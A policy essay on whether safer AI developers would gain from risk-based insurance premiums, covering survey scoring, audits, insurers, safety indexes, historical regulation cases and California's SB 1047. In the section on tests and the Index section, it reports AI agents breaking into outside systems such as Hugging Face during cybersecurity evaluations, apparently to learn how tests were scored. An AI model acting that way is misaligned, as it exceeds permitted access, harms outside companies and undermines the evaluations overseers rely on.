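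The example also assumes that customers see the two services as identical. Suppose instead that an extra unit sold by the rival lowers the safer developer's price by only g times as much as an extra unit of its own. The safer developer then gains over having no scheme only if

f₂ > 2f₁ / g

The rival's fee must be more than twice as high if the services are identical (g = 1), and more than four times as high if g is one-half. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. However, they may not find another developer's model just as good.

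Some customers may also pay extra for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an AI provider can charge businesses more for a safer model because safety problems cost those businesses money. A developer could then profit from better safeguards without any public scheme. But customers have less reason to pay to protect other people, and many of the worst disasters would mostly harm people who had never bought the product.

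Another assumption is that customers become more sensitive to price as it rises. If they don't, even a flat premium can raise every developer's profits. Suppose a 1% increase in price always reduces demand by about 0.8%. The two developers would still charge $53.33 with no premium, but a flat premium of $12 would raise the price to $85.33 and each company's profit by about 10%. The premium makes both of them sell less, which they would already have done if each could trust the other to do the same. *Effects of Cost Changes on Oligopolists' Profits* (Kimmel, 1992) shows that whether a company gains from a shared cost increase depends on its market share, the number of companies and the shape of demand. Demand for AI may be far more sensitive to price than in this example, in which case a flat premium would reduce profits.

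The example holds fees fixed, but a rival paying $18 would want to become safer. Lowering its fee to $6 would raise its profit from $544 to $982, so it would spend up to $437 on the improvement. The safer developer's profit would then fall from $1,248 to $982, less than it earned before the scheme. A developer that supported the premium only to burden its rival would therefore need to expect the rival to remain less safe for some time.

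The example also leaves out the damage that one company's disaster could do to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that face a growing risk of disaster as AI capabilities outrun safety. A single disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, yet under some conditions they race ahead anyway. A safer developer in that position might accept a premium that lowered its profits today.

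Suppose the safer developer discounts future profits by 10% a year and faces a 5% yearly chance that a disaster will shut down the industry. With no scheme, its future profits are worth roughly its yearly profit of $1,111 divided by 0.15, or about $7,400. A fee of $10 for the developer and $14 for its rival would cut that yearly profit to $982. If the fees also cut the yearly chance of disaster to 3%, its future profits would be worth about $7,550. The developer would then be better off with the scheme, even though its rival's fee is much less than twice its own.

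These results all assume that the government gives each developer the right score. If it swapped the $10 and $14 fees, the safer developer would earn $747 instead of $982, which is less than it would earn under the flat premium.

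## How a developer's risk would be scored, and who would score well

Car insurers can set premiums from millions of past claims. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to work from, so a government charging developers by risk would have to score them on something else. Its choice of method could determine which developers paid least.

### Asking experts and competitors

Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program, the proposed fee for each large training run, would base its prices on a survey. Every developer that trains a model above a certain amount of effective compute would have to join. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. Experts inside and outside government, along with the developers, would estimate how likely the disasters are. The survey might run once a year, and a company that skipped the latest one couldn't train a new frontier model.

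Nobody can check these estimates against the facts, at least until a disaster happens. Trout would therefore pay respondents according to the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than respondents predicted:

information score = log (actual share / predicted share)

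Suppose respondents predict that 25% of them will put the yearly chance of some disaster above 1%, but 40% actually do. Those who gave that answer score ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The rest score ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22.

The rule rewards honesty because people can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the group predicts, and so will expect an honest answer to score best. This works only if the expert expects most others to be honest too. Even then, the survey measures what experts believe, and they could all be wrong.

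The wording of the questions would determine whether the fee rewarded safety. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is "for an AI trained on compute x." Under that question, any two developers using the same amount of compute would pay the same fee whatever their safety practices, which makes it a flat premium. But Trout also mentions an "individualized fee," which would require some questions about particular companies or safeguards.

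Developers have a financial reason to understate their own risk. Suppose 100 respondents, including the developer, estimate the chance that it causes a $100 billion loss, and their answers count equally. If the developer reports a risk of 0.1% when it believes the risk is 0.5%, the average falls by 0.004 percentage points and its fee falls by $4 million. To remove that incentive, the scheme would have to pay the developer at least $4 million more for an honest answer than for the false one. With ten respondents, the difference would have to be at least $40 million. Trout wants independent experts to far outnumber developers, and suggests either making the payments much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee.

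If the agency ignored those answers, a developer could affect only what its competitors paid. The developers could all pay less by agreeing to rate one another as safe. But each would gain by breaking the agreement and reporting high risks, because that would raise its competitors' fees without changing its own. Trout presents this as a way to stop developers from underreporting, and would add heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers.

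It would also tempt developers to exaggerate. In the example with 100 respondents, a developer that rated a competitor at 0.9% instead of 0.5% would add $4 million to that competitor's fee. It might gain little, since a fee on training would bring it new customers only if the competitor trained less or left the market. But if four developers did the same in a survey of ten people, they would add $160 million.

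Developers know little about one another's private safeguards, so even their honest survey answers might mostly reflect reputation. The survey would then favor companies that safety researchers already admire, and developers would have a reason to court the experts who take part.

Trout acknowledges that the survey mechanism needs more testing. On the MATS page *Cristian Trout*, which recruits researchers to help design a federal backstop, Trout calls forecasting catastrophic risk well enough to price it "the critical challenge." The page also raises the possibility of requiring security measures without pricing risk.

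### Audits, incidents and tests

A government could use auditors' findings instead. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that government-overseen private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, and a backstop could also offer them lower premiums. But Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, since an auditor known to be strict might lose business.

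Audits would probably favor companies with detailed written policies, because these give an auditor something to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine developers, lists published safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none for the other four. A developer could also make an audit easier to pass by promising less. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. An auditor who checked only whether companies kept their current promises would miss these changes.

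Scoring developers on their past incidents would favor those that had weaker models, had fewer users, or tested little. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments both require companies to disclose severe incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity encourages reporting, but an insurer couldn't use an anonymous report to set a particular company's premium.

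Trout and colleagues also suggest basing prices on safety test results, much as cyber insurers might hire hackers to test a customer's security. This would favor developers whose models do well on the chosen tests, even if the company is careless in other ways. Alibaba's models did better than expected on the Index's safety benchmarks, although the company's overall grade was D-. Developers could also train their models to pass the tests, or submit a safer version than the one they use internally.

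The models might also interfere with the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

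### Insurers and a mutual

Weil would rather have developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges them loses its own money. That gives insurers an advantage over auditors, but a public backstop would weaken it. Suppose insurers cover each developer's first $20 billion of losses and the government covers the rest. One developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year for the first and $20 million for the second, so it would rate the second as five times safer. But the second developer's total expected losses, including the government's share, are $1 billion a year, ten times those of the first.

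Insurers may also misjudge risk. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five surveyed businesses said they had mature rules for autonomous agents. Past losses will be a poor guide to future ones, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months.

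The federal terrorism insurance program asks insurers to estimate the losses from hypothetical attacks, and AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI. This would help the government estimate the size of a loss, but not identify the developer most likely to cause it.

Insurers would probably judge big customers more favorably, because those customers can take their business elsewhere. Trout notes in the 2025 paper that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout would prefer a single specialized insurer for a few major developers, ideally a *mutual*, which its customers own. Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual in Philadelphia in 1752 to insure houses against fire, and it encouraged people to build with brick, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the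 key to making AI secure*.

In September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani proposed such a mutual for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. All three work for the same AI insurance company. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Members would see evidence that outsiders can't, and could lose money if they ignored it.

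A mutual's members would have a more direct reason to exaggerate one another's risks than in Trout's survey. If the mutual needs $600 million a year, every extra dollar it collects from one member is a dollar the others don't have to pay. The mutual would probably also favor its founders, because the largest members might write standards that match their existing practices or use incident reviews to keep newcomers out.

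But members of a mutual also gain when their competitors become safer. A related proposal in Lawfare would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't pay for. Each company would then benefit from developing safety tools and sharing them widely, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Sharing those tools would help rivals instead of raising their costs.

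### Is there a stable leader?

Anthropic has ranked first in each of the last three editions of the AI Safety Index, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table combines the July 2026 grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The scores use the American grade scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
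|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | F | 0.33 |

For the 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The evidence came mostly from public documents and a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims independently and that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor safety.

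Going by the letter grades, more than half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from two areas, governance and information sharing. In existential safety, the area closest to what a backstop would cover, both companies got a D+. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same letter grade. Some indicators don't directly measure the chance of a disaster, such as whether a company completed the institute's own survey and how it engages with proposed safety laws. If hundreds of millions of dollars depended on the grades, companies would probably fight over the indicators and who sat on the panel.

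The 2026 edition also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the attack on Hugging Face. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes what followed as "one alarming announcement after another." Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta confirmed a similar case (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). Google's model entered three companies' systems (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s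 AI*, September 2026).

The four companies that had these incidents rank highest in the Index, so good grades for safety practices don't guarantee that a company can contain its models. Lower-ranked companies aren't necessarily safer, though, since the top four may have had these incidents partly because they build capable models and test them for hacking ability.

The incidents don't produce a clear ranking among the four either. A count would put Meta, with one reported case, ahead of Anthropic, with four. OpenAI would probably rank last on scale, because hundreds of its agents took part. An assessor who cared about intent might be lenient toward Anthropic's models, which had been told that nothing was real, though that account comes from Anthropic's own investigation.

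Anthropic is a stable leader in one index of safety practices, but the order changes quickly lower down. Between December and July, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Other ratings might agree with the Index partly because they share material. The Index borrows its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings. The grades don't measure how likely a developer is to cause a catastrophe, so the premiums for a C+ and a D+ could be almost equal or ten times apart.

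### Betting on a future score

A developer deciding whether to support a risk-based premium has to guess how it will score in future years. In the earlier example with two developers, fees of $6 and $18 gave the safer one a profit of $1,248 and its rival $544. Each would have earned $860 under a flat premium and $1,111 with no scheme. A developer that didn't know which of the two scores it would get would need an 81% chance of the better one to expect more profit than with no scheme, but only a 45% chance to expect more than under the flat premium.

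Uncertainty alone therefore wouldn't make a developer prefer a flat charge. But a bad score could cost it more than the higher fee, because customers might leave and people suing the company could quote the score in court. If this cost the developer another $200, it would need a 57% chance of the better score to prefer the risk-based premium. A developer that had promised investors steady profits or borrowed heavily might want better odds still, because a flat charge is predictable.

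A developer that helps write the criteria can improve its chances of scoring well. The Index suggests what each company might ask for. Anthropic would do well if the criteria emphasized detailed safety frameworks and openness, and OpenAI if they emphasized outside testing. Google DeepMind could argue for credit for watermarks, which identify AI-generated content, and Meta for the rewards it pays to people who find flaws in its systems. Developers could also try to influence Trout's survey, because the government would choose its questions and its list of disasters. A list dominated by cyberattacks would be expensive for a company whose models excel at hacking.

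Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, which recommends standards and pricing methods for AI insurance. They took part as individuals, and according to the report, their employers don't necessarily endorse it. Their involvement isn't evidence of lobbying, but any government designing a premium would probably need similar help from developers, who know the most about their own models.

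Companies could defend most of these criteria as good safety practice, which would make self-interested lobbying hard to spot. But some of the criteria would have little to do with catastrophes. Watermarks, for example, can help people recognize fake videos, but they wouldn't stop an engineered virus. A discount for watermarks would shift costs from one developer to another without making such a disaster less likely.

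## What other regulated industries show

Several industries have had safety or environmental rules that cost some companies much more than others. Economists have tried to determine whether the favored companies profited. It is usually harder to determine whether those companies had wanted the rules.

### Cotton dust

Workers who breathe cotton dust for years can develop byssinosis, or brown lung, a disabling disease. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust in textile mills. The industry's trade association challenged the rule in court and lost at the Supreme Court in 1981. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the decision raised serious doubts about basing such rules on cost-benefit analysis.

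Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that the rule could make efficient textile companies richer by raising prices more than it raised their costs. They tested this with an *event study*, which uses share prices to estimate what investors think a piece of news is worth. Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 2% in the month of the news, we would expect the shares to rise 3%. If they rise 5% instead, the *abnormal return* is the extra 2%.

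*Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) used monthly returns for 14 textile companies over 12 months, centered on 1980, the year the rule took effect. It found positive abnormal returns both for companies that used cotton and for those that used man-made fibers.

Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, reached a different conclusion after studying daily stock returns around 17 events in the rule's history. No single event moved share prices enough to be distinguished from ordinary fluctuations. Together, the events seemed to have cut the cotton companies' market value by about 23%, though the results were also compatible with an insignificant loss. Larger cotton companies had no advantage over smaller ones.

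The studies disagree partly because they measure investors' reactions to different events. By 1980, investors had known the rule's contents for two years, so they probably learned little from its start date. Textile shares could also have risen over 12 months for many other reasons, such as man-made fiber companies gaining from their cotton rivals' higher costs or the whole industry having a good year. Daily returns avoid most of this problem, although they can miss news that leaks out gradually. The evidence for a loss therefore looks stronger than the evidence for a gain, but both are uncertain.

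Hughes and colleagues also had reason to doubt that prices would rise much. Foreign mills were outside the rule, like the exempt developers in the earlier example, and could quickly sell more cloth in the United States if American mills charged more.

Share prices only reflect what investors expected, and almost everyone overestimated what the cotton dust rule would cost. OSHA had forecast that mills would have to spend $550 million on equipment, in 1977 dollars, and other forecasts were higher. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (2000) puts the actual cost at $153 million. Mills bought new machines, which were also more productive, instead of adding ventilation to old ones. Even so, Viscusi (1985) judged in *Cotton dust regulation* that the rule cost far more than its health benefits were worth.

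Feroz and colleagues examined company accounts instead of share prices and found that the surviving companies became more efficient after 1981, and that the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. Between 1974 and 1991, the number of small textile-mill companies in their data fell by 43%, compared with 24% for large ones. Among clothing makers, small and large companies disappeared at about the same rate. But OSHA counted 21% more textile establishments with fewer than 20 workers in 1992 than in 1977. These findings may be compatible, because the database covered mostly listed companies, and a small listed company is much bigger than a workshop with 19 employees. The company counts in the data were also falling before the rule took effect, and imports were putting pressure on American companies throughout.

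Once the mills had bought the new machines, their trade association stopped fighting the limits. By 1985 it agreed with the textile workers' union that the limits should stay as they were, according to OSHA (1985). The mills wouldn't have recovered their spending if the limits had been repealed, and repeal might have helped competitors that hadn't spent anything. An AI developer could be in the same position after building what a rule requires, so its support for keeping the rule wouldn't show that it had wanted the rule in the first place.

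### Unionized companies and large plants

Bartel and Thomas studied which American manufacturing industries gained or lost from safety and environmental regulation from 1974 to 1978. They measured safety regulation by the fines OSHA imposed on each industry, and environmental regulation by what the industry spent on controlling pollution. Heavier regulation was associated with lower profits on average, but with higher profits in heavily unionized industries and in those concentrated in the North and Midwest.

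Their explanation for the union effect resembles the theory about AI developers. Unions had already pushed their employers to make plants safer, so a safety rule mostly raised the costs of nonunion competitors. The regional effect came more from how the government wrote and enforced its rules. Northern plants tended to be older, for example, so they often escaped the stricter pollution standards for new ones.

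The evidence on company size is weaker. Bartel and Thomas conclude that large, unionized northern companies were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of small, nonunion southern ones. But in industries with average unionization and an average location, regulation lowered profits at every plant size they evaluated. Industries with larger plants mostly lost less, and size stopped helping at about 205 workers per plant. Gains were clearer in wages than in profits, perhaps because workers captured much of the benefit. Bartel and Thomas also compared whole industries, so they had to infer that money moved between companies within them.

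Pollution rules seem to have hurt small plants. In *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* (1983), Pashigian compared the 20 manufacturing industries with the highest pollution-control costs to the 20 with the lowest. In the high-cost industries, small plants' average market share rose from 25% in 1958 to 30% in 1972, then fell back to 25% by 1977, after Congress had passed major laws on air and water pollution. Small plants in the low-cost industries gained market share between 1972 and 1977. After accounting for energy prices and OSHA's rules, Pashigian estimated that small plants' share in the high-cost industries would have been about 32% in 1977 without environmental regulation.

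Large plants didn't necessarily profit from small plants' losses, since everyone's costs went up. Pashigian left open whether the surviving plants earned more than before, and whether the owners of large plants had foreseen their advantage.

Companies that accept pollution limits may still object to paying for pollution. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) explain why in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*. A limit lets a company emit the permitted amount for free. It can also raise the company's profits by restricting output across the industry, although the gain lasts only if something keeps new competitors out. A pollution tax charges for every ton the company still emits, and businesses have opposed such taxes almost unanimously.

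A risk-based premium resembles the tax, because a developer would pay for whatever risk remained after its precautions. Unlike the tax, the premium would buy the developer insurance, but as we have seen, that insurance may be worth much less to the developer than it costs. A developer with stronger safety practices might therefore support mandatory testing and still oppose a premium.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

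Manufacturers once put chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer, resisted strict controls for years but began supporting international limits in 1986. The following year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half.

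DuPont still didn't want to go further. In early March 1988 it told US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions," in a letter quoted in Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*. Later that month, it announced that it would phase out CFCs. In a business school case, INSEAD (2026) asks why the company hadn't acted in the early 1970s.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, the company had promising alternatives, and international regulation offered it and a few other producers "new and more profitable chemical markets." The replacements were two families of chemicals, HCFCs and HFCs. HCFCs still damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs do. The producers were willing to give up CFCs but defended the substitutes. An industry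 group that DuPont had helped found told Congress that these substitutes could be used well into the next century, according to Multinational Monitor (1990).

DuPont gave Congress a different account, saying it had responded to rapid advances in the science and developed alternatives. Smith (1998) finds some truth in both versions. The facts changed, and so did DuPont's interpretation of them, but the company put its shareholders first throughout.

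The dates also suggest that both motives mattered. DuPont can't have acquired its alternatives in the few weeks between the letter and the announcement, but during those weeks a scientific panel reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont probably changed its mind that month because of the report, and could afford to because it already had alternatives.

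DuPont made more CFCs than any other company, but it was also well prepared to sell their replacements. Similarly, the developer that gains most from an AI rule might be the one best prepared to comply, whatever its past safety record.

A premium probably wouldn't help a safer AI developer as much as the CFC phase-out helped DuPont. The Montreal Protocol and its later amendments forced customers to replace CFCs. A premium would make riskier AI models more expensive but leave them on the market.

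### Bank deposit insurance

American deposit insurance is the closest match to risk-based charges on AI developers, because it is a public program that moved from flat premiums to risk-based ones. Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933 to repay depositors when banks failed. It did so over the opposition of the American Bankers Association, which objected partly because well-run banks would have to pay for the failures of badly run ones. For almost 60 years, the FDIC charged every bank the same rate on its deposits.

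A wave of bank failures emptied the FDIC's insurance fund in 1991, and that year Congress ordered the agency to base banks' premiums on risk. Government officials had been the most visible advocates of this change. The FDIC recommended it in 1983, and the Treasury did so in early 1991. Banks put much of their effort into other parts of the bill, such as proposals to reduce the deposit coverage that small banks relied on to attract customers. The economists Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan found that rivalry between large and small banks, and between banks and insurance companies, helped explain how members of Congress voted on the bill.

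From 1993, the FDIC sorted banks into nine groups according to their capital and their examiners' ratings. The safest group paid 23 cents a year for every $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31 cents. A bank with $1 billion in deposits would therefore have paid $2.3 million a year in the safest group and $3.1 million in the riskiest, a difference that gave banks little reason to lobby.

The differences soon mattered even less. The fund had recovered to its target of $1.25 for every $100 of insured deposits, and a 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks while the fund stayed at or above that level. The FDIC still had a risk-based formula, but in the late 1990s it placed more than 90% of banks in the group that paid nothing for insurance.

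An institution's premium could depend more on its industry's past losses than on its own current risk. Savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, had a separate insurance fund that was still recovering from the industry's collapse in the 1980s. For much of 1996, even the safest associations paid 23 cents per $100 of deposits, while comparable banks paid almost nothing. The associations wanted banks to help pay for the old losses, and banks objected that they hadn't caused them. Congress imposed a one-time charge of about $4.5 billion on deposits insured by the savings and loan fund and made banks share the interest on bonds that had financed an earlier rescue.

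Free insurance created a new dispute. Hundreds of new banks opened without ever paying a premium, and brokerages such as Merrill Lynch moved billions of dollars of customers' cash into insured accounts. Older banks complained that they had filled the fund and newcomers were diluting it. In the debate that led to the Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005, bank trade groups asked for credit for past payments, and community bankers also wanted higher coverage limits.

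The law gave banks that had paid into the system by the end of 1996 about $4.7 billion in credits toward future premiums, and it raised the coverage limit for retirement accounts from $100,000 to $250,000. In return, the FDIC could again charge every bank. Its rates from 2007 ranged from 5 cents per $100 of deposits for the safest banks to 43 cents for the riskiest.

The credits depended on how large a bank's deposits were in 1996, so a careless bank could get more than a careful one if it was larger that year. A careful bank that opened in 1997 got nothing. Developers that paid into an AI scheme early might ask for similar credits, which would put late entrants at a disadvantage however safe they were.

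The 2010 fight over deposit insurance premiums was about bank size. Premiums still depended on domestic deposits, but large banks also raised a lot of money by borrowing and by taking deposits abroad. As a result, banks with less than $10 billion in assets paid about 30% of the premiums while holding about 20% of the industry's assets. Community bankers lobbied for premiums based on a bank's total assets minus its tangible equity, which is roughly the owners' own money. Congress adopted this in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis.

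The change raised the large banks' share of premiums from about 70% to about 80%. If the total stayed the same, small banks would pay about a third less and large banks about a seventh more.

Community bankers could defend this as a charge for risk, since heavy borrowing had helped cause the crisis. But a bank's size is a poor guide to how carefully it lends. The FDIC adjusted for risk separately, with a new scorecard for large banks. A cautious large bank could still pay more than before because the government had changed the base to which it applied the rate.

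Safer banks don't seem to have led the push for risk-based premiums in 1991, 2005 or 2010. Size and past payments better explain which side banks took. Some safer banks may have supported the reforms because riskier banks would pay more, but trade groups that represent both kinds have little reason to campaign for charging some members more than others.

### From thousands of banks to a few developers

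The banks' behavior is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because there were so many banks. The United States had more than 7,000 insured banks and savings institutions in 2010. If one safe bank had spent money lobbying for higher charges on risky banks, thousands of others would have shared the benefit. Keohane and colleagues point out that this free-rider problem discourages companies from lobbying on their own. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so each would keep a larger share of any gain and could more easily identify which rivals would pay the higher charges.

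Community banks also had influence because there were so many of them. Nearly every member of Congress represented some, and together the banks could win political fights against much larger companies. Frontier developers are few and concentrated in a handful of places, so a small one couldn't count on the same sympathy from Congress. It might instead look for allies among the businesses that use its models.

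Disputes over what to charge for would probably carry over to AI. Banks argued over whether to base charges on deposits or assets, and AI developers could argue over computing power, revenue or numbers of users. A developer with many users and relatively little computing power would clearly benefit from a charge on computing power, and it would know this before anyone had rated its safety.

An AI scheme could also stop charging after a few years of low losses, as the FDIC did. In the earlier example, accurate premiums cost the careful developer $100 million a year and the careless one $500 million. If the government capped the fund at $6 billion and no disaster occurred, the fund would be full in ten years. Both developers would then pay nothing, and the careless one would save five times as much. The careless developer might therefore accept risk-based premiums in exchange for a low cap.

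## California's SB 1047 and SB 53 as a test

California's legislature has passed two bills on catastrophic AI risks, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Neither bill insured developers or charged them a premium, but each stood to cost some developers more than others. Several companies told lawmakers what they wanted kept or removed, so we can compare their requests with the theory's predictions.

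### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered new versions of these models if retraining cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. No model was large enough to be covered yet. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

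SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it from theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety framework. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, or of at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general.

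If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power could have owed $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for each later one, plus damages. These limits rose with the size of the training run, much like a premium scaled to computing power.

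The part of the bill most like a risk-based premium was its test of whether a developer had taken reasonable care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety framework, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and whether the framework was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer could therefore have increased its rivals' expected liability by improving its own framework.

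The two developers described earlier have a 0.1% and a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss. Suppose a court would hold the careful one liable for 20% of the disasters it caused, because its framework was better, and the careless one liable for 80%. If both could pay in full, the careful developer would owe an average of $20 million a year and the careless one $400 million. Accurate insurance premiums would be $100 million and $500 million a year. The careful developer would pay a fifth as much under the liability rule as under insurance, and its rival would still pay $380 million more than the careful developer. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $180 million of expected yearly losses.

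A developer with stronger safety practices could therefore prefer this kind of liability to a risk-based premium, especially if it would be unable to pay full damages. If neither company could pay more than $20 billion, their average costs would fall to $4 million and $80 million.

SB 1047 is useful evidence of how developers react when a government proposes to judge their precautions, which it would also have to do to set a risk-based premium. The bill can't show how they would respond to a regular charge or what they would pay for public insurance, since the earlier draft let the state collect fees only to cover its administrative costs.

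The legislature also had to decide how to judge a model's risk before it was trained. An early version of the bill exempted models without dangerous capabilities, but developers had to claim the exemption before they started training. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could test a model that didn't exist yet. The committee removed the exemption, so every covered developer would have had the same basic duties. A government charging a fee for each training run, as Trout proposed in 2024, would face the same problem if it tried to rate the model in advance.

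### Anthropic's two letters

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it didn't support SB 1047 but would if lawmakers made a long list of changes, most of which would have weakened the bill. Anthropic wanted to eliminate the proposed regulator, called the Frontier Model Division, and stop the state from suing over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. The state could still have acted against a company that failed to publish or follow a safety framework, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe, but each company would have decided what to put in its framework.

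In return, Anthropic wanted weak precautions to count against a developer after a catastrophe. The quality of the developer's safety framework would help determine whether it had taken reasonable care, even if someone else had misused its model. Anthropic wrote that companies that doubted the danger could choose not to prepare for it, but "at their own peril."

The draft that preceded this letter already required the regulator to propose jury instructions comparing a developer's framework with those of similar companies, though the courts could have declined to use them. Anthropic asked lawmakers to put framework quality into the law itself. The final bill did so and kept the comparison with rivals.

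Anthropic argued that the state could easily choose the wrong standards because AI safety was such a new field. If it had mainly wanted to burden its competitors, we might expect it to have asked for strict standards that it already met. Anthropic's own framework was the first in the industry and less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months on it, yet applying it to a product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities." A company this unsure about its own rules might reasonably worry about failing a regulator's test, even if its rivals were less careful.

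An agency setting a risk-based premium would have to make similar judgments before any disaster. Anthropic's letter therefore suggests that a developer with stronger safety practices could oppose such a premium because it didn't trust the agency to recognize those practices. A mistaken rating can leave the safer developer worse off than a flat premium would.

By August, lawmakers had adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. They had dropped the Frontier Model Division and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. Wiener told KQED that the changes were largely meant to improve the bill's chances with other lawmakers and the governor.

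On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it wasn't certain. It still worried that the state might impose standards indirectly through its rules for auditors, and that the attorney general could ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. Even so, it thought complying would be feasible "for companies like ours."

Anthropic also pointed out in the letter that some competitors had no safety framework and that others had been vague about theirs. It wrote that, as a company that "invests heavily in safety," it wanted to encourage the same attitude across the industry. This fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, because making competitors spend more on safety would reduce Anthropic's cost disadvantage. But a company that only wanted its competitors to be safer could have written the same thing.

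Anthropic came closest to discussing a premium in its letter, where it listed possible incentives for developers to make their safety plans effective, including stronger liability, private regulators and "regulation of insurance." It didn't say who would provide the insurance, who would set the price or whether developers would have to buy it. If the law required private insurance, insurers could price the risk themselves. A public backstop might instead leave pricing to a government agency, and Anthropic had just asked lawmakers to remove an agency from the bill. Its openness to regulating insurance is therefore weak evidence that it would support a public risk-based premium.

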